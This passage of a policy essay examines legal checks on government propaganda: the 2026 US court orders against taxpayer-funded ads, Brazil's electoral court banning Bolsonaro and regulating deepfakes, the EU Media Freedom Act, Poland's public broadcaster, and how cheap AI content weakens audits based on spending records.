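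Courts acted faster than he expected. Common Cause, a watchdog group, sued in New York, and the Democratic National Committee sued in Washington. By mid-October Judge Jennifer Rochon in New York had temporarily blocked the ads. Two of them still aired hundreds of times after her deadline, and the Justice Department apologized, explaining that Homeland Security had learned of the order late. On October 28 Judge Loren AliKhan in Washington froze the $20 million.

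By then the dispute had moved to online videos. In one, Trump spoke from the Oval Office and promised viewers, "If the Republicans win, you will each have $5,000 in your pocket." On October 30, four days before the vote, Rochon ordered the government to take down this video and two others. She said voters were being "directly asked to support one political party over another", according to *Biden-appointed judge blocks Trump ads days before midterms* (Mollman, 2026).

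The plaintiffs had wanted at least 13 ads removed. Rochon left the rest up because a president may explain and defend his policies, and she thought the government would probably win on many of them, according to *Judge orders 3 taxpayer-funded Trump administration ads to be pulled from TV* (Neumeister and Swenson, 2026). She also barred authorized third parties, including MAGA Inc., the political committee that backs Trump, from showing the three videos. The Democrats had told the Washington court that MAGA Inc. was already broadcasting videos from the White House's YouTube channel. The German court anticipated this problem in 1977, when it told the government to keep its brochures from political parties.

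After the election, both judges declined to issue longer-lasting orders. Rochon accepted that the problem could recur before another election but found no imminent harm. The temporary orders had restrained the government for about six weeks in all. The White House had said that Trump's political committee would not reimburse the cost of the ads.

The effect on votes was probably small. At Chen and colleagues' estimate of $100 per persuaded voter for online ads, the full $20 million would have won about 200,000 votes nationwide. The orders show that American courts can act before an election when somebody sues in time. The plaintiffs could sue in time because the ads named their sponsor and the budget records showed where the money came from.

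### Brazil: losing the right to run

On July 18, 2022, less than three months before Brazil's presidential election, President Jair Bolsonaro summoned foreign ambassadors to his official residence and told them, without evidence, that the country's voting machines were open to fraud. State broadcaster TV Brasil and his social media accounts carried the speech (Peoples Dispatch, 2023). The Democratic Labor Party took the case to the Superior Electoral Court, which runs Brazil's elections and judges disputes about them.

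Bolsonaro lost the election that October. In June 2023 the court ruled five to two that he had abused political power and misused the media, and barred him from running for office until 2030 (International IDEA's *Former President Bolsonaro banned from public office for 8 years* (2023)). The court's president, Alexandre de Moraes, stressed that Bolsonaro had used public resources (The Brasilians' *TSE Renders Bolsonaro Ineligible for Eight Years*). The ban kept him out of the 2026 election, although by then the Supreme Court had also convicted him of plotting a coup.

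The speech cost the state very little, and the punishment did not depend on the amount. That makes it a much stronger deterrent than the American ban. A leader who thinks only about the odds will hold back if

q × L > g × V

where q is the chance of punishment, L is what the punishment costs the leader, g is how much the manipulation raises the chance of staying in office, and V is the value of office. Suppose, with made-up numbers, that office is worth 100 and that manipulation adds 5 points to the chance of keeping it, for a gain of 5. If the punishment is a reprimand worth 1, the leader will not hold back even when it is certain. If the punishment is a ban from office worth 100, a chance of just over 5% is enough.

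Cheap AI content lowers q, the chance of punishment, because an operation with no staff leaves fewer people who could expose it. If AI cut q from 10% to 4%, the same ban would no longer deter the leader in this example.

In February 2024 the court extended its approach to AI. It banned deepfakes in campaigns, required labels on other AI-made material, and restricted chatbots that pretend to be a candidate. A candidate who uses a deepfake can lose the right to run or, after winning, the office itself. The rules first applied in that year's municipal elections. They go further than American federal law, which allowed Georgia's Republicans to show a deepfake of Senator Ossoff without a label. But judges still have to connect a fake to a candidate. A campaign can leave the making of fakes to anonymous supporters, and a rival could even plant one to get the candidate disqualified.

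Critics say the court has too much power. It writes the campaign rules, enforces them and judges violations, and three of its seven members also sit on the Supreme Court, which hears appeals against its decisions. During the 2022 campaign, the court let its president order platforms to remove false posts within two hours and extend an order to identical posts without a new request. Bolsonaro, who is not a neutral observer, called his punishment "inexplicable", according to the Buenos Aires Times. But many Brazilians who dislike him also worry that one official can decide what is false in the middle of a campaign.

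The best argument for the Brazilian court's powers is that it can rule quickly, since a ruling two years later, as in Germany, would not help a candidate who lost because of a lie. That speed is also why an incumbent would want to control such a court. Its presidency rotates, and by custom was due to pass before the 2026 election to Kassio Nunes Marques, whom Bolsonaro had appointed to the Supreme Court and who had voted to acquit him. Brazil's check on propaganda therefore depends unusually heavily on who holds a few seats.

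### The European Media Freedom Act

The European Union has tried to regulate the money and appointments behind media capture. Most of its Media Freedom Act has applied since August 8, 2025. Governments must choose the heads of public broadcasters through open procedures, may dismiss them early only in exceptional cases, and must give the broadcasters adequate and predictable funding. Public bodies must distribute state advertising by objective criteria that they publish in advance, and report each year which outlets they paid and how much. Member states may exempt local authorities with fewer than 100,000 inhabitants.

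These rules target the methods Fidesz used in Hungary. Átlátszó had to go to court to learn what the prime minister's office spent on advertising. Under the act, the office would have to publish the payments every year, so anyone could compare them with the outlets' audiences.

Enforcement is the weak point of the European Media Freedom Act. National regulators do much of the monitoring, and in Hungary Fidesz had chosen every member of the regulator. The European Commission can take a government to the EU's Court of Justice, but such cases last for years. The Hungarian government had asked that court to annul the act before it took effect, and the Media and Journalism Research Center found that by November 2025 the act had changed none of the main arrangements in Hungary. The Commission opened proceedings against Hungary in December 2025. Hungarian voters removed the government four months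 later, long before the case could have produced a judgment. Google and Meta had limited Fidesz sooner by choosing to end political advertising on their platforms.

The act might do more in a country where capture is just beginning. A government that still cares about its standing in the EU, and whose regulator is still independent, has more to lose from an annual list of favored newspapers.

### Poland's public broadcaster before and after 2023

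Poland shows how rules that protect public broadcasters' managers can also protect partisan ones. Within weeks of the Law and Justice party's 2015 election win, parliament ended the terms of the managers of public television and radio and let a minister pick their successors. In 2016 it gave the power to appoint them to a new National Media Council, where the party had a majority. The Constitutional Tribunal found part of the changes unconstitutional that December, but the council kept its power. The main public broadcaster, TVP, became openly hostile to the opposition. International observers of the October 2023 election concluded that TVP had clearly promoted the ruling party.

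Poland's Law and Justice party controlled the public broadcaster but still lost its majority. Turnout was a record 74%, and TVN, the largest private news channel, had remained independent. In Hungary, too, the opposition won even though the government controlled the public broadcaster.

Donald Tusk's new government wanted to change the public broadcaster TVP at once, but the old ruling party, Law and Justice, still controlled the National Media Council, and its ally President Andrzej Duda could veto new laws. In December 2023 the culture minister dismissed the managers anyway, using his powers as the owner's representative under company law. The news channel TVP Info went off the air, and Law and Justice politicians occupied TVP's offices. Duda vetoed extra funding for the public broadcasters, and the minister put the companies into liquidation, which let him keep control of them. Poland's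 Helsinki Foundation for Human Rights, a frequent critic of the previous government, had serious doubts about the legal basis for the minister's actions. TVP was still formally in liquidation in 2025.

If the Media Freedom Act had applied earlier, it would have made the 2015 takeover of Poland's public media harder, but also the 2023 dismissals, because the managers appointed by Law and Justice could have claimed the same protection. Such a rule keeps a broadcaster independent only if it was independent when the rule took effect. Hungary's new government must similarly decide whether to leave in place a regulator whose members have nine-year terms.

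Neither Polish government got the election result it might have hoped for from TVP, the public broadcaster. Law and Justice lost power in 2023, and Donald Tusk's candidate, Rafał Trzaskowski, lost the presidential election in 2025.

### Do strong courts keep democracies alive?

Individual cases cannot show whether courts and similar institutions generally protect democracy. *How Democracies Prevail* (Boese, Edgell and colleagues, 2021) looks for a pattern among democracies since 1900. It treats avoiding democratic decline altogether and stopping a decline before the country becomes an autocracy as separate stages. In recent decades, only about one in five democracies that began to decline avoided breakdown.

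Strong judicial constraints on the executive were associated with resilience both before and after decline began, while wealth was associated only with avoiding decline in the first place. This agrees with Alderman's doubt that economic development is enough to protect a country, and it suggests that courts matter most once an incumbent has begun to undermine elections.

The finding is a correlation, and it is hard to interpret because of how researchers measure judicial constraints. The data come from V-Dem, a research institute in Sweden that asks country experts to rate political institutions. Its index of judicial constraints covers both whether the courts are independent and whether the executive respects the constitution and obeys court rulings. A country can therefore score well because its courts are strong or because its leader never tried to defy them.

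A made-up example shows how misleading this could be. Suppose 20 of 100 democracies have leaders who want to end free elections, and 16 of those leaders start by weakening the courts. Eight of these 16 leaders' democracies break down, as do two of the other four, but none of the remaining 80 do.

| | Countries | Breakdowns | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weakened courts | 16 | 8 | 50% |
| Strong courts | 84 | 2 | 2% |

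In this example, democratic breakdown is about 20 times as common where courts are weak, even though the courts have no effect. Boese and colleagues reduced this problem by controlling for factors such as wealth and past democracy, but nobody can measure what a leader intends. A better test would need courts that became stronger or weaker for reasons unrelated to the leader's plans, and such cases are rare.

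Still, there is good reason to think that part of the effect is causal. The governments of Russia and Peru could not have taken over NTV and Channel 2 so easily if the courts had been independent, which suggests that courts protect democracy at least partly by protecting other institutions that inform voters.

According to V-Dem's 2025 report, freedom of expression was worsening in 44 countries, more than for any other part of democracy that the institute tracks, and governments that were undermining democracy used media censorship more than any other method. This does not prove that censorship causes democratic decline, but it does suggest that such governments expect to gain more from silencing others than from spreading more of their own messages.

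### Which costs the checks raise

Each legal limit makes a different part of rule by manipulation more expensive.

| Check | Cost it mainly raises | What a challenger has to show | If content is free |
|---|---|---|---|
| German neutrality rule | Reach, through official channels | A minister or ministry used public office against a competitor | Still applies |
| US propaganda ban | Discovery, but only slightly | An agency spent public money unlawfully | Applies in law, but the spending is hard to find |
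| Brazilian ban from office | Discovery | A candidate abused power or the media | Still applies if the source is known |
| EU rules on state advertising | Silencing, through media capture | Payments favored friendly outlets | Payments remain visible |
| EU rules on public broadcasters | Reach and silencing | The government interfered with managers or funding | Still applies |

Courts, auditors and media law do little to raise the cost of producing propaganda. Brazil bans deepfakes, but a banned video is as cheap to make as a legal one. This gap matters less than it seems because production was already the smallest part of the cost of manipulation in Peru and China. A plural press is more expensive to silence, and free content does not change that unless there is enough of it to bury the press's stories.

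### When propaganda leaves no budget trail

Auditors find propaganda by tracing payments, which works well for media capture. A government that buys friendly newspaper coverage with state advertising still has to pay the owner, with or without AI. The EU's rules on state advertising should therefore remain useful, but they mainly cover what a government pays others to publish. They don't apply easily to a ministry's own chatbot or to what it posts on its own accounts.

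The American ban is more vulnerable to AI. The EPA could not say what its campaign had cost because employees had done it as part of their ordinary work. In November 2026 the Justice Department made a similar argument about the White House videos, telling the court that staff on regular salaries had made them, so there was "no diversion of appropriated funds". The freeze on the $20 million had worked against the television ads because there was a sum to freeze. AI lets a small salaried staff make far more material, so a government could more often claim that its propaganda cost nothing extra.

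Even when AI persuasion costs the government money, the amount may be too small to notice. At the five cents per conversation that Chen and colleagues paid, a million chatbot conversations would cost $50,000, less than the EPA spent on graphics and videos for a single rule. If the government held the conversations through an official service, it would not have to pay to reach people either.

Checks that don't rely on spending records have to examine the messages themselves. Germany's court did this when it judged a press release by who had published it and whom it attacked. To check private conversations, auditors would need the government's instructions to its chatbot and records of what the chatbot told people, or they could regularly ask it the same questions and compare the answers. The order on "woke AI" already requires American agencies to obtain some documentation from AI vendors,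 but the officials who receive it answer to the president.

*AI Governance under Political Turnover* (Peterson 2026) models what happens when one government builds a review system for AI and a less scrupulous one inherits it. Some government actions are clearly allowed, some are clearly forbidden, and many lie in between. To handle the unclear ones consistently, the system needs fixed criteria for passing or flagging an action. Those criteria deter open violations, but a later government can submit one version after another until it learns exactly what passes. In the model, once open violations are too risky, making the system both easier to audit and more standardized can increase this danger.

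Peterson writes about administration in general, but GAO's rulings on propaganda are published criteria of this kind. The 2026 television ads named their sponsor, which ruled out a charge of covert propaganda. A government could have a language model revise each message until it fits the precedents, for example by connecting every attack on the opposition to official business, as the tweet GAO cleared in 2019 did.

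Peterson proposes letting outsiders see what the system does while limiting how freely they can test it, rather than having governments keep fewer records. For propaganda, that would mean giving courts, journalists and opposition parties access to a government chatbot's records, and judging messages by their overall effect as well as by a checklist. The German test, which weighs content, form and timing together, comes closer to this than GAO's categories do. Its drawback is that honest officials also find it harder to know in advance what they may publish.
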